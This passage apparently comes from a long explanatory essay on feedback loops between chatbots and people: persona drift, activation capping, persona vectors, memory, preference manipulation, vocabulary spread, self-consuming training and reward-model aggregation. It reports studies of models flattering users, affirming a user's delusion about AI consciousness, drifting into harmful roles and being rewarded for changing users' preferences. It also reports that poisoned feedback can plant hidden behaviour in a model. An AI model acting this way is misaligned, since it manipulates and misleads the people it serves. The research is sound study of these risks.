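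Reani, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction*, followed much longer conversations to see which way models drift. They had a language model write the user's side of 100 conversations, each 100 turns long, about entertainment, finance, medicine and mental health, then replayed these lines to three models. Each model went through every conversation three times: once with no special instructions, once as a sarcastic adviser who mocks the user, and once as a cold, machine-like adviser. Another language model, calibrated on ratings from five people, scored the 90,000 replies on 7-point scales.

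For each line, the researchers compared the persona's reply with the same model's default reply. If the sarcastic reply scored 6 for inappropriateness and the default scored 2, the distance was 4. For the sarcastic persona, they averaged the distances for harm, negative emotion and inappropriateness. For the cold persona, they averaged the distances for empathic language and how human the model seemed.

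| Model | Sarcastic persona: distance from default, early and late turns | Cold persona: distance from default, early and late turns |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.78 → 1.16 | 2.71 → 1.96 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.84 → 1.12 | 2.61 → 2.12 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.80 → 3.65 | 2.97 → 2.51 |

With sarcastic personas, DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini moved about 60% of the way back to their defaults, while Gemini stayed almost as sarcastic. The cold personas grew warmer in all three models but moved only 15–28% of the way back. Reani and colleagues call this "lock-in" to an emotional default, which seems too strong for personas that kept most of their coldness.

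The models can't have been adapting to how users reacted, because the users' lines were fixed in advance. But the fixed lines may have contributed to the drift. A real person would probably object to being mocked, while these users ignored it and stayed civil, which may have led the models to reply civilly too. The software also dropped older parts of long conversations, so a model's early sarcastic replies could disappear from the text it was continuing.

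Drift toward the default was stronger in finance, medicine and mental health than in entertainment. Over 100 turns, the sarcastic persona's distance fell by 1.55 points in the first three subjects and by 0.67 in entertainment. Someone who wants an impersonal medical adviser may therefore have to repeat the request. A reminder seems to help in long coding sessions, where *ContextEcho* (2026) examined persona drift with 23 models from ten organisations. Condensing the history didn't reliably reset a model's manner, but adding a single "anchor" to the conversation largely restored it.

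### The assistant axis

A model can also drift away from its default. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, developed a way to measure this inside the network. As a model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far and determine the next word. The researchers, some of them at Anthropic, had three open models play 275 characters, including consultants, jesters and ghosts, and answer the same 240 questions as each. They averaged the activations for each character and compared them with the activations from ordinary replies:

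assistant axis = average activations as the assistant − average activations across the characters

The result is a direction in the space of activations. Projecting a new reply's activations onto it gives one number, which falls as the model moves away from its usual assistant role. To check that the direction affects behaviour, the researchers pushed the activations away from the assistant end. Qwen's replies then included an invented human past, with a birthplace in São Paulo.

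The researchers next had other language models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their default when helping with code or writing, but drifted from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in discussions of AI's nature. In one staged conversation, a user came to believe they were uncovering AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. Qwen assured them, "You're touching the edges of something real".

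Most of this drift seems to depend on what the user has just written. The meaning of the latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous reply. A practical request can therefore bring a model back. In another test, the researchers told Qwen to play a broker who helps with insider trading. After several ordinary questions about investing, it returned to the assistant range and refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs.

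This helps reconcile the two kinds of drift. Reani's models started in unusual roles, and a long series of requests for advice could draw them back toward the assistant. Lu and colleagues started with the ordinary assistant and found that emotional or philosophical messages drew it away from that role. The two studies also define the default differently. Reani and colleagues compared each persona with the same model's uninstructed reply at the same point in the conversation. If that reply had become more intimate, a cold persona could move toward it while moving away from the assistant as Lu and colleagues define it.

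Lu and colleagues also used the axis to limit drift, with a method called activation capping:

new activations = *h* − *v* × min(*h*·*v* − τ, 0)

Here *h* is the current activations, *v* is the axis (scaled to length 1), *h*·*v* is the model's position on it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10, the formula adds 3 units along the axis when the model is at 7 and changes nothing when it is at 12. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a dangerous role, without lowering the combined score on four tests of ability. Without capping, those prompts worked 65–89% of the time, which means many would still succeed with it.

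In replays of the staged conversations, the capped models responded more cautiously to delusions and suggested that isolated users talk to other people. But most of these tests used simulated users, and none of the three models was among the most advanced. A character far from the assistant also isn't necessarily harmful, since an angel is about as far from it as a demon is.

### Persona vectors

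Persona vectors measure particular traits, whereas the assistant axis can't show whether a model has become flattering or merely poetic. A team that included Jack Lindsey of Anthropic, who also worked on the assistant axis, introduced persona vectors in 2025 and showed that they can detect character changes caused by fine-tuning.

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, built vectors of this kind for six traits in a small Llama 3.1 model. For sycophancy, they told the model to be sycophantic in one set of replies and honest in another. They discarded replies that didn't show the intended trait and subtracted the average activations of the honest replies from those of the sycophantic ones. The resulting vector *v* gives a score for any later moment in a conversation:

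score = (*a*·*v*) / ‖*v*‖²

where *a* is the activations at the end of the user's message and ‖*v*‖ is the vector's length. The score is available before the model writes a word, so an interface can warn the user in advance.

To test the vectors, the researchers wrote standing instructions that asked for each trait at levels from 1 to 10. The scores explained at least 90% of the variation in the requested level for all six traits. An earlier system, from *Neural Transparency* (2025), did about as well for some traits but explained only 56–57% of the variation for sycophancy and encouragement, and 34% for hallucination (making things up).

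Detecting a trait that someone has openly requested is easier than detecting one that develops gradually. When Karny's team simulated conversations with an ordinary assistant, messages designed to draw out empathy raised the empathy score by 0.66, while those designed to draw out sycophancy raised the sycophancy score by only 0.06. The model may not have become much more sycophantic, or the vector used to measure sycophancy may have missed the change. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), emotional validation was rare in the replies used to build a sycophancy vector, so such a vector might miss flattery that takes the form of comfort.

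Karny and colleagues also showed the scores to users. In an experiment with 246 people, participants who saw a chart of the six traits gave ratings closer to the chatbot's internal scores, and a chart that updated after every message helped more than a fixed one. The researchers measured accuracy against the same scores that the chart displayed, so learning to read them helps users only if the scores are right.

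### Memory between conversations

Memory lets one conversation affect later ones. According to *Recalling Too Well* (2026), software usually extracts short notes from a conversation, later retrieves the ones that seem relevant, and inserts them into the text the model reads. *PersistBench* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini appear to add a fixed set of notes at the start of each conversation. A note can therefore be included in a conversation where it doesn't apply. If a presenter asks for encouragement the night before a talk, and the product saves "prefers encouragement to criticism", the model may still be given that note a month later, when the presenter wants it to find the flaws in a contract.

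Memory may also make a model more sycophantic. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that several models agreed more when they had a profile of the user. Llama 4 Scout was an exception, perhaps because it was bad at building profiles, and information about the user didn't increase sycophancy in GPT-5.1. The effect also depends on what the model records, and a note such as "wants mistakes pointed out" might reduce flattery.

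*When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined how a chatbot with memory treated people over time, using data from 110 people who talked to GPT-4.1 weekly for four weeks. A language model sorted each user message by the kind of vulnerability it expressed and each reply by what it did, such as giving advice, asking a question or agreeing. The researchers then estimated how likely each kind of reply was after each kind of message, while also accounting for how conversations tend to continue.

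GPT-4.1 gradually became less likely to ask distressed users follow-up questions. When users described inner distress, the probability fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points from the first week to the fourth. When an outside event had upset them, it fell by 6.5 points a week, or roughly 20 points over the same period. For inner distress, replies that set limits, challenged the user or referred them elsewhere became more common, by 3.7 points a week. Only 8% of replies in this category actually challenged what the user had said.

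Chu and colleagues see this as a gradual withdrawal from people who need help thinking through their distress. It doesn't look like a chatbot learning to please. A more favourable explanation is that a chatbot needs to ask less when it remembers the user. The mix of distressed and ordinary messages stayed about the same, so a change in topics doesn't explain the trend, but users may have written about their problems in greater depth. The study had no comparison group using the same chatbot without memory, so it can't establish that memory caused the change.

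The average may also hide differences between users. In exploratory comparisons, the chatbot asked people with more depression, anxiety and loneliness fewer questions about upsetting events. It gave those who felt closest to it more warmth and less advice when they asked for help.

### People who select the output

In all these cases, the model's input text changed. A person who stands between a model and its audience can change what the audience sees without changing how the model behaves. If one in ten of a model's drafts is funny and an editor publishes only those, readers will see a reliably funny writer. Chai's best-of-N selection worked the same way, with a reward model in place of the editor.

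Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on X, is a public example. Its creator, Andy Ayrey, screened its posts, so followers could not tell from the account alone how much of its character came from the model and how much from Ayrey's taste. Screening alone changes only which posts are published. Followers can also affect what the model writes if their replies are included in the text it is given before writing the next post.

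Botto, an art project that the artist Mario Klingemann helped launch in 2021, generates images for people to vote on and auctions the winners. Choosing a winner affects only which image gets sold, but the project also uses the votes to adjust its prompts and a "taste model" that decides which images voters see next. The votes therefore change the system around the image generator, even if the generator itself stays the same. A shift in the style of the winning images could come from the voters' choices or from these adjustments, and separating the two would require examining the images that voters never saw.

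### People who edit the output

Editing gives people more control than selection, because they can add what the model would never have written. Baumler, Bao and colleagues, in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, tested whether editing is enough to make a model's text sound like the editor. They analysed the work of 81 people on tasks where personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, apologies and condolence letters. Each participant wrote two texts alone and edited four drafts that an OpenAI model had written from their notes. Software then compared the style of the texts.

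Editing moved the texts about half a standard deviation closer to the participant's own style, and they came to resemble that participant's writing more than other people's. Some of the most effective edits introduced unusual punctuation or apparent typos. Others replaced a phrase like "an amazing spirit, one whose generosity knew no bounds" with "an amazing man".

But the edited texts still resembled the model's writing more than the participant's own, by about 1.4 standard deviations. They were more varied than the unedited drafts but less varied than what people wrote alone. An edited text was also closer in style to other participants' edited texts than to its editor's unassisted writing. These comparisons may exaggerate the gap, because the samples of each person's own style came from different tasks, and people may write apologies differently from wedding vows.

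Participants didn't seem to notice the difference. They rated the texts they had edited and the ones they had written alone as equally representative of their style, and 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit a model's draft in future when style mattered. They may have missed traces of the model, or the software may have measured features they don't consider part of their style.

The participants changed the texts without changing the model. But if a developer later trained the model on such texts as examples of human writing, it would learn partly from its own style. Meta's annotators sometimes rewrote bad replies from the company's characters, and Baumler and colleagues' results suggest that such rewrites may keep more of the original than the annotators realise.

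## When the system changes the people who judge it

People get used to the systems they judge, though developers usually treat people's preferences as a fixed target for training. If using a chatbot changes what people like, how they talk or what they believe, their later feedback partly reflects the chatbot's earlier influence on them. Good ratings then don't prove that the chatbot gives people what they originally wanted.

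### Preferences that a system can influence

Suppose a user dislikes being praised by a chatbot. They score a conversation with praise at −1 and one without it at 0. After one conversation with praise, however, they come to expect it, and from then on they score praise at +1. Whether the chatbot should praise them in each of ten conversations depends on which of their preferences counts:

| Preference used to score all ten conversations | Always praise | Never praise |
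|---|---|---|
| The user's preference at the time of each conversation | +8 | 0 |
| The user's preference at the start | −10 | 0 |
| The user's preference at the end | +10 | 0 |

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar example, in which a system can turn someone into a conspiracy theorist who is then glad to see conspiracy theories. The paper shows that adding up the scores people give at the time, as some recommender systems do, can reward a system for changing its users. In the praise example, the change loses the system one point and brings a net gain only from the third conversation, so a system that plans only one or two conversations ahead would not gain from it. But planning less far ahead causes other problems. A system that maximises the next click will choose clickbait, even if it later loses the user's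 trust as a result.

Counting only the initial preference protects this user, but it would also stop a system from helping people, as a therapist might, to change in ways they would later welcome. The system would also keep praising a user who expected praise from the start but later tired of it. Collecting new feedback may not help, because a user who has come to expect praise will ask for more.

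Carroll and colleagues compared eight rules for deciding which preferences count, and each either encouraged questionable influence or risked being too cautious to be useful. The most cautious rule allows only behaviour that every possible version of the person would prefer to having no system. It rules out the praise, but in some of their examples it leaves nothing the system may do. They liken standard RLHF to the rule that counts the person's final preferences, since annotators judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or persuaded them. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people usually manage to help one another acceptably without settling which preferences count.

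Most preference training scores one reply at a time, which limits how much a model can gain by slowly changing someone's tastes. When a company picks versions by month-long A/B tests, such changes have more time to improve a version's results.

### Changes in standards and attachment

Experience with better chatbots seems to make people harder to please. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, using only models that hadn't changed in that time. For the same pair of models, the share of votes in which people called both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. In the 14 pairs with many votes in both years, that share rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. It also rose among repeat voters, whom they identified by network address, so a change in who was voting can't be the whole explanation.

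The better model in each pair won about the same share of the decisive votes throughout 2024. Preference pairs may therefore stay valid longer than thumbs-up ratings, which depend on what people expect at the time. However, the data didn't include the text of the answers, so the styles people liked may still have changed.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on how people's ratings of an AI change as they use it. For four weeks, 2,028 UK adults talked to a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's activations so that some versions sought a relationship with the user, through humour, personal disclosures and simulated emotion, while others were cold and formal. In the first conversation, people rated the relationship-seeking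 versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the friendly versions and warmed to the formal ones.

Attachment, by contrast, increased. People were sadder when conversations with the relationship-seeking versions ended, by 6 points on average, and this sadness grew over the month, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose access. They also became more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, although four weeks of use brought no detectable benefit to their psychological or social health. Since the friendly version lost most of its advantage in ratings over the same month, whether a company thought it was doing better or worse would have depended on which of the two measures it tracked.

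People may also come to prefer AI to other people. In two experiments reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), people who had shared their emotions with an AI were more likely to choose an AI over a human for their next such conversation. They chose immediately afterwards, so the effect may have been brief. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) followed people for three weeks and reports the effect in its title.

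Some apparent changes in preference are only noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in the PRISM data where a person scored an identical reply differently on different occasions. In 57% of them, the content gave the person little basis for a stable opinion, and in 32% the person could reasonably have judged the reply by more than one standard. Only one case looked like a genuine but unstable preference. Unstable answers are still a problem for a model trained on them. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), models made more errors in predicting the moral choices of people whose answers shifted, and in three of four tests these errors increased over time.

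### Chatbot vocabulary in human speech

Researchers have tracked chatbots' influence on language through words that the models overuse, such as "delve". Written text is weak evidence that people's own language has changed, because a chatbot may have written it. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) therefore studies speech. Its data, since extended to April 2026, cover 824,634 podcast episodes that software classified as unscripted conversation.

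Researchers estimated how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT by combining the usage trends of other words that had followed a similar course before ChatGPT's release. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than this estimate, with an uncertainty range of 22% to 63%. The increase was about 30% in business and education podcasts, and there was no clear change in sports podcasts. Of the 36 words most characteristic of GPT models' writing, 28 became more common in science and technology podcasts, though the increase was statistically credible for only 13.

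Speakers later used "delve" less often. By the end of the data, it was 15% less common than expected in science and technology podcasts and 35% less common in a sample of podcasts of all kinds. Yakura and colleagues suggest that people began to avoid the word once it became known as a sign of AI writing. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less attention and remained more common than expected.

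The researchers also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that always used one word rather than its synonym, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud for an imagined human partner. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time, and only 15 had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary. People pick up words from one another in much the same way. The experiment covered a single session, so it doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

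Other studies found similar increases, but the cause is less clear. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) reports a moderate rise in AI-associated words in unscripted English, but many of these words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so language models may have sped up an existing trend. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that words overused by GPT-4.1 had become more common in news text while comparable words had not, but chatbots may have written some of that text.

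These findings suggest how a loop in vocabulary could work. Juzek and Ward's raters slightly preferred abstracts containing overused words, training can amplify such a preference, and people then pick up the words from the model. The loop would be complete only if those people also preferred replies containing the words. A taste for familiar wording makes that plausible, but nobody has tested it, and exposure can eventually put people off a word, as happened with "delve".

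### Bias passed between people and AI

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) tested whether a bias can grow as it passes from people to an AI system and back to other people. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were, on average, more sad or more happy. Exactly half the sets were more sad, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time.

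The researchers then trained an image-recognition network on these answers, and it labeled 65% of the sets "more sad". A new group of 50 people first did the task on their own and said "more sad" for 49.9% of the sets. In another 300 trials, they saw the network's answer after giving their own. Their first answers gradually became more biased, reaching 61% "more sad" in the last block of trials. They couldn't have been copying the network's answer for each set, because they hadn't seen it yet.

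The bias didn't grow when people took the network's place. People who had seen the first group's answers said "more sad" 55% of the time, and those who then saw this second group's answers showed no significant change. Both the network's stronger bias and participants' belief that the answers came from an AI mattered. Participants ended up saying "more sad" 55% of the time when the researchers told them that the network was a person, and about 55% when the researchers presented human answers as an AI's.

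The network exaggerated the bias because the human answers were noisy. It showed a 3-point bias when trained on accurate answers with a 3-point bias added. When trained on random answers with the same bias, it learned nothing about faces and output "more sad" every time, because that was the more likely label. Preference training can similarly turn a 60% preference into something a model does almost always.

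An AI's influence can also make people more accurate. In another experiment, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were heading to the right, and their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 points when they worked with an accurate algorithm. A biased algorithm shifted their estimates by a comparable amount, but they thought the accurate one had influenced them more. A further test used Stable Diffusion, an image generator that showed white men in 85% of its pictures of financial managers. After seeing such pictures, participants more often picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager.

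Glickman and Sharot followed the bias around the loop only once, from people to the network to new people. They didn't train another network on the second group's answers, so the experiment doesn't show that the bias would keep growing. The participants also never learned the right answers, whereas someone who relies on a chatbot at work will discover some of its mistakes.

### Retraining on what people select

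People can influence future models by choosing which outputs to share, even if their own tastes stay the same. Midjourney, for example, produces four images for each request, and users usually enlarge only their favourite. JourneyDB, a public training dataset, consists of such enlarged images.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens if developers repeatedly train models on these selections. In each round, a model produces *K* outputs, a person picks one with a probability proportional to exp(reward), and the next model learns to imitate the picks. Nobody trains a reward model, yet if *K* is large, *t* rounds have the same effect as RLHF with β = 1/*t*. For any *K* of at least 2, they proved that

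new average of exp(*r*) ≥ old average + [(*K* − 1)/*K*] × variance of exp(*r*) / exp(*r*max)

where *r*max is the highest reward any output can earn. The average therefore rises as long as the model's outputs differ in reward, and it rises fastest when they differ most. It stops only when all the remaining outputs have the same, highest reward. If one output is best, the model ends up producing nothing else. If many are equally good, the model keeps them all in their original proportions, so the loss of variety depends on how finely people discriminate.

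In the earlier casual-tone example, 20% of replies are casual at first, and people prefer them 60% of the time. If users choose between two replies and the next model learns only from their choices, the casual share rises to 23% after one round, 64% after ten and 94% after twenty.

Fresh human data can stop this. If half of each round's training data is human writing that stays 20% casual, the model's casual share settles at 24%. Ferbach and colleagues proved that with enough such data, the model stays within a fixed KL distance of the human data, while the average reward remains above its starting level. They illustrated this with small images from ten categories, using software to select those that a classifier recognised most confidently. Some categories crowded out others, even though the selection didn't explicitly favour any. When they mixed in real photographs, the categories stayed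 roughly equal.

The anchor works only if the human data don't follow the model. In the extreme case where human writing always became as casual as the latest model's, the share would again climb toward 100%, only more slowly. Yakura and colleagues argue that human language is no longer an independent anchor, since people have begun to pick up chatbots' habits. Their claim seems too strong for language as a whole, because their evidence concerns a small set of words and people abandoned the best-known one.

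Direct contamination is a more immediate problem. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) examined more than 5 million webpages and estimates that hardly any contained AI-written text before 2022, but almost a quarter did by August 2026. The most central pages in the web's network of links were the least likely to contain it, so a developer that favours those pages will collect less of it.

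Paid annotators may use chatbots too. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to summarise research abstracts. They estimated from keystrokes and writing style that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model. The figure is old, and a worker has less to gain from a chatbot when choosing between two replies than when writing a summary. But when an annotator asks a chatbot which reply is better, or has it write an example answer, the model's taste is recorded as a human's.

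### When tastes and models change together

Ferbach and colleagues assumed that people's preferences stay the same. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let them change, so that after each round the users' taste moves part of the way toward the model's average output. Without outside data, the system has many possible end points, and any output that starts with a large enough lead in both the model and the users' taste eventually drives out the others. With enough outside data, the system ends in the same place wherever it began.

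In one test, simulated users started out liking pictures of aeroplanes, and after 20 rounds these had gone from about 10% of the model's output to over 95%. When the users started out liking cats, cats came to dominate the output instead. When real photographs made up 90% of the training data, all ten categories stayed close to equal in both cases. A smaller share can also preserve variety if the developer chooses the photographs well. When about a third of the data was real photographs, mostly of categories at risk of disappearing, those categories stayed above a target of 8% each.

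The users' taste moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round, and changing this rate mainly affected how fast their taste shifted. The collapse in these tests therefore came largely from repeated selection. The shift in taste would make the collapse harder to reverse, because by the end the users would no longer miss what had disappeared.

### The lock-in hypothesis

Beliefs might converge in the same way as tastes. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, argue that if chatbots learn people's opinions and repeat them back with authority, a population can become permanently confident in something false. In their mathematical model, *n* people each gather evidence about some quantity and consult one AI, which learns from all of them. Each person treats the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count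 that opinion twice. The AI then learns from their increased confidence and passes it on. The group fails to reach the truth if

*n* × *a* × *h* > 1

where *a* is the weight the AI gives to each person's belief and *h* is the weight each person gives to the AI's. With 100 people, it's enough for both weights to be slightly above 0.1.

This condition is easy to meet only if the AI doesn't give each person less weight as the group grows. If it averages their opinions, *a* is 1/*n* and the condition becomes *h* > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that trust may shrink in large groups, and that fact-checking and AI abilities that don't come from people work against lock-in.

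In one simulation, 100 agents, all played by a small GPT model, repeatedly consulted an AI authority that had read their opinions. On all four topics, including whether population decline is good for young people, the agents converged near one end of the range of opinion. But language models told to trust an authority may change their opinions more readily than people would, and the agents received no new evidence about the topics.

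Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real use in WildChat, a collection of users' conversations with GPT models. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages, and checked whether the trend changed suddenly when the site switched to a new version of GPT. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches they could test. Over the whole period, however, variety fell in GPT-4 conversations and rose in GPT-3.5 conversations. When they followed heavy users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

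A feedback loop is only one possible reason for these drops. A new version may be better at certain tasks and attract more requests for them, and anything else that changed around the same date would look the same in the data. Even a real loss of variety wouldn't establish lock-in, because people can ask a chatbot about fewer subjects without changing their minds about any of them. Qiu and colleagues call the evidence early and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. They propose randomised experiments, which chatbot companies are best placed to run.

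### Becoming alike from both sides

If people adopt a model's habits, the model can become more human-like without changing. Suppose a model uses a word 20 times per million words and people use it twice. If people start using it four times, the model will use it five times as often as they do, down from ten. The model may also become more likely to pass as human, because interrogators compare a witness with their idea of how people write.

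Speakers first used "delve" more, as chatbots did, and later used it less, as did newer GPT models. Because both changed, comparing models with current human speech can't show how much of any convergence came from the models and how much from people. Researchers can separate the two by also comparing each new model with human text from before November 2022, when ChatGPT was released. Chen, Zheng and Zhu used a similar method for Arena votes. Adjusting for changes in how voters judged other unchanged models reduced the apparent decline in any one model from 1.40 points a month to 0.19.

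## Who steers the system

Millions of people may judge a chatbot's replies, but the company that makes it decides how to use their judgements. It chooses whom to ask, which replies to show them and how to turn their choices into a score. It then decides how much weight to give that score relative to others, such as safety, and whether to release the resulting model. For example, Meta relied mainly on paid annotators, and OpenAI gave users' approval more weight than its testers' doubts before the April 2025 update.

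### How one reward model pools conflicting tastes

Suppose three groups of raters compare warm, plain and formal replies to the panicking presenter:

| Share of raters | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | Warm | Plain | Formal |
| 30% | Plain | Formal | Warm |
| 15% | Formal | Plain | Warm |

Warm replies beat both plain and formal ones in 55% of comparisons, and plain replies beat formal ones in 85%. If raters compare each pair of styles equally often, the Bradley–Terry formula fits these results best with rewards of 0 for formal, 0.71 for warm and 0.99 for plain. The reward model therefore scores plain replies highest, although most raters prefer warm ones. It predicts that plain beats warm 57% of the time, but the true figure is 45%. One number per style can't reproduce all three results, and the large win over formal replies raises the score for plain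 ones.

Training then exaggerates the difference. If a model starts out using the three styles equally often, ideal RLHF with β = 0.1 makes 94% of its replies plain and 6% warm. Only about one reply in 20,000 is formal, even though 15% of the raters like that style best.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proved that reward models of this kind always rank options by their Borda count, a score from an old voting rule. An option's Borda count is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other options. Here it is 65% for plain, 55% for warm and 30% for formal. Fitting the reward model minimizes its average error, which is smallest when, for every style, the predicted win rates add up to the same total as the real ones. A style with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate against every rival, so it must also have a higher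 real total.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) points out that a Borda count can fail to pick an option that beats each of the others head to head, as happens here with warm replies. There is still a case for the rule, because nobody ranks plain replies last, while 45% of raters rank warm ones last.

The result also depends on which replies the raters see. If the developer had left out formal replies, warm replies would have had the highest reward, even with no change in the raters' preferences.

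Minorities lose most when they care much more about an issue than the majority does. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions and whose users mostly come from wealthier families. Most of these users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so training teaches the chatbot to mention it less. If a mention lowers usefulness by one point for 80% of users and raises it by 20 points for the other 20%, it adds 3.2 points on average. But the reward model learns only from comparisons, and 80% of those favour the answer without the mention.

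Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always work out which option has the higher average benefit from comparisons alone, however many people make. A company could ask people how much they care, but the researchers note that catering to the most extreme preferences could be dangerous too.

Researchers have proposed a reward model that gives each reply a range of scores instead of a single one, so that a wide range reveals disagreement. They tested it on HH-RLHF, where some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. In one version, differences between replies explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two, which revealed a conflict that nobody had labelled. Another version, which scored replies by the bottom of their range, preferred the harmful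 answer to 13% of prompts designed to defeat safety training, compared with 25% for an ordinary reward model, but was slightly worse at recognising helpful answers. A developer who finds such a conflict still has to decide whose preference to follow.

### Which views the comparisons can reveal

One response is to sample raters better. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) includes groups of participants matched to the United Kingdom and United States censuses. It links each rating to a profile of the rater, so researchers can see who disagrees with whom. All the participants spoke English.

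Even a perfectly representative group can only choose among the replies it sees. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of someone who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If the model only writes secular replies, people's choices among them won't reveal this difference in preference.

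Researchers, most of them at Meta, surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four replies to each. For most requests, three of the replies were at different points on one of two scales from research on values. One scale runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from concern with security to concern with self-expression. People's choices varied widely on both scales in every country. The researchers then had 21 language models answer the same requests, and nearly all the English replies fell at the secular and self-expressive ends. The models' range covered only 41% of the participants' preferences.

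That figure probably overstates the gap. Each person saw 20 requests, and only about 14 concerned these two scales, so some of the spread among people is chance, whereas the models' scores were averaged over every request. The models' narrowness is clearer from their replies. Raters usually see four replies at a time, and sets of four from the models included at least one traditional reply only 15% of the time and at least one security-minded reply 30% of the time. Making the models choose words more randomly didn't reliably make the replies more varied.

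The two figures rose to 60% and 53% when the researchers asked one model to write four replies together and make them represent diverse values. This worked better than taking replies from 21 different models. Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a public collection of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. In 44% of cases, the raters also explained their choice.

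### Preferences passed on through neutral conversations

Raters might also pass on their views without expressing them. If raters from one country prefer a certain kind of reply to recipe questions, a model trained on their choices might pick up their politics too.

A small experiment used PRISM conversations on neutral subjects to test whether the raters' country affects a model's style and opinions. Researchers trained four copies of a very small Qwen model with DPO, each on about 600 preference pairs from raters in one country: the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile or Mexico. The American version used slightly more colons and the British one slightly more question marks. A classifier trying to tell their writing apart was right 53% of the time, which is no better than guessing given the margin of error. On survey questions about political and social issues, none of the models was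 reliably closer to the opinions of its own raters' country. All four, including those trained on Chilean and Mexican choices, were closest to American and British opinion.

The experiment is weak evidence that such transfer doesn't happen, because the model and datasets were so small. But it suggests that what a model learned before preference training can matter more than who the raters are.

Models can pass traits to other models through training data that seems unrelated to those traits. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to favour owls. The effect depended on both models starting from the same base model, so the experiment doesn't show that human raters could pass on their tastes the same way. The result is more relevant when language models write or judge the preference pairs,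 as they did for Olmo 3.

### Organised voting and corrupted feedback

Pooling votes can give people a reason to misstate their preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this is a known weakness of the Borda count. In the example above, the 55% who like warm replies could make them win if about half of that group claimed to prefer formal replies to plain ones. The tactic is risky because if the whole group did it, formal replies, which they like least, would win. Changing the voting rule doesn't remove the problem. A theorem in voting theory shows that any rule for picking one winner from three or more options will sometimes reward misreporting, unless it lets a single person decide.

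Small organised groups can also have an outsized effect, which is how Microsoft explained what happened to Tay. In a 2025 simulation of Chatbot Arena, Huang and colleagues estimated that about a thousand dishonest votes could change a model's place in the ranking if the site had no defences. They worked with the site's operators to add some. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr found that corrupted feedback in training data could plant hidden harmful behaviour in a model, but that small amounts often misled the reward model without changing the finished assistant.

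Companies can limit the damage by checking for coordinated activity and capping how much any one source contributes. However, people who organise a campaign may simply want the same thing, and a filter that removes their feedback as a suspected attack would silence them.

### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

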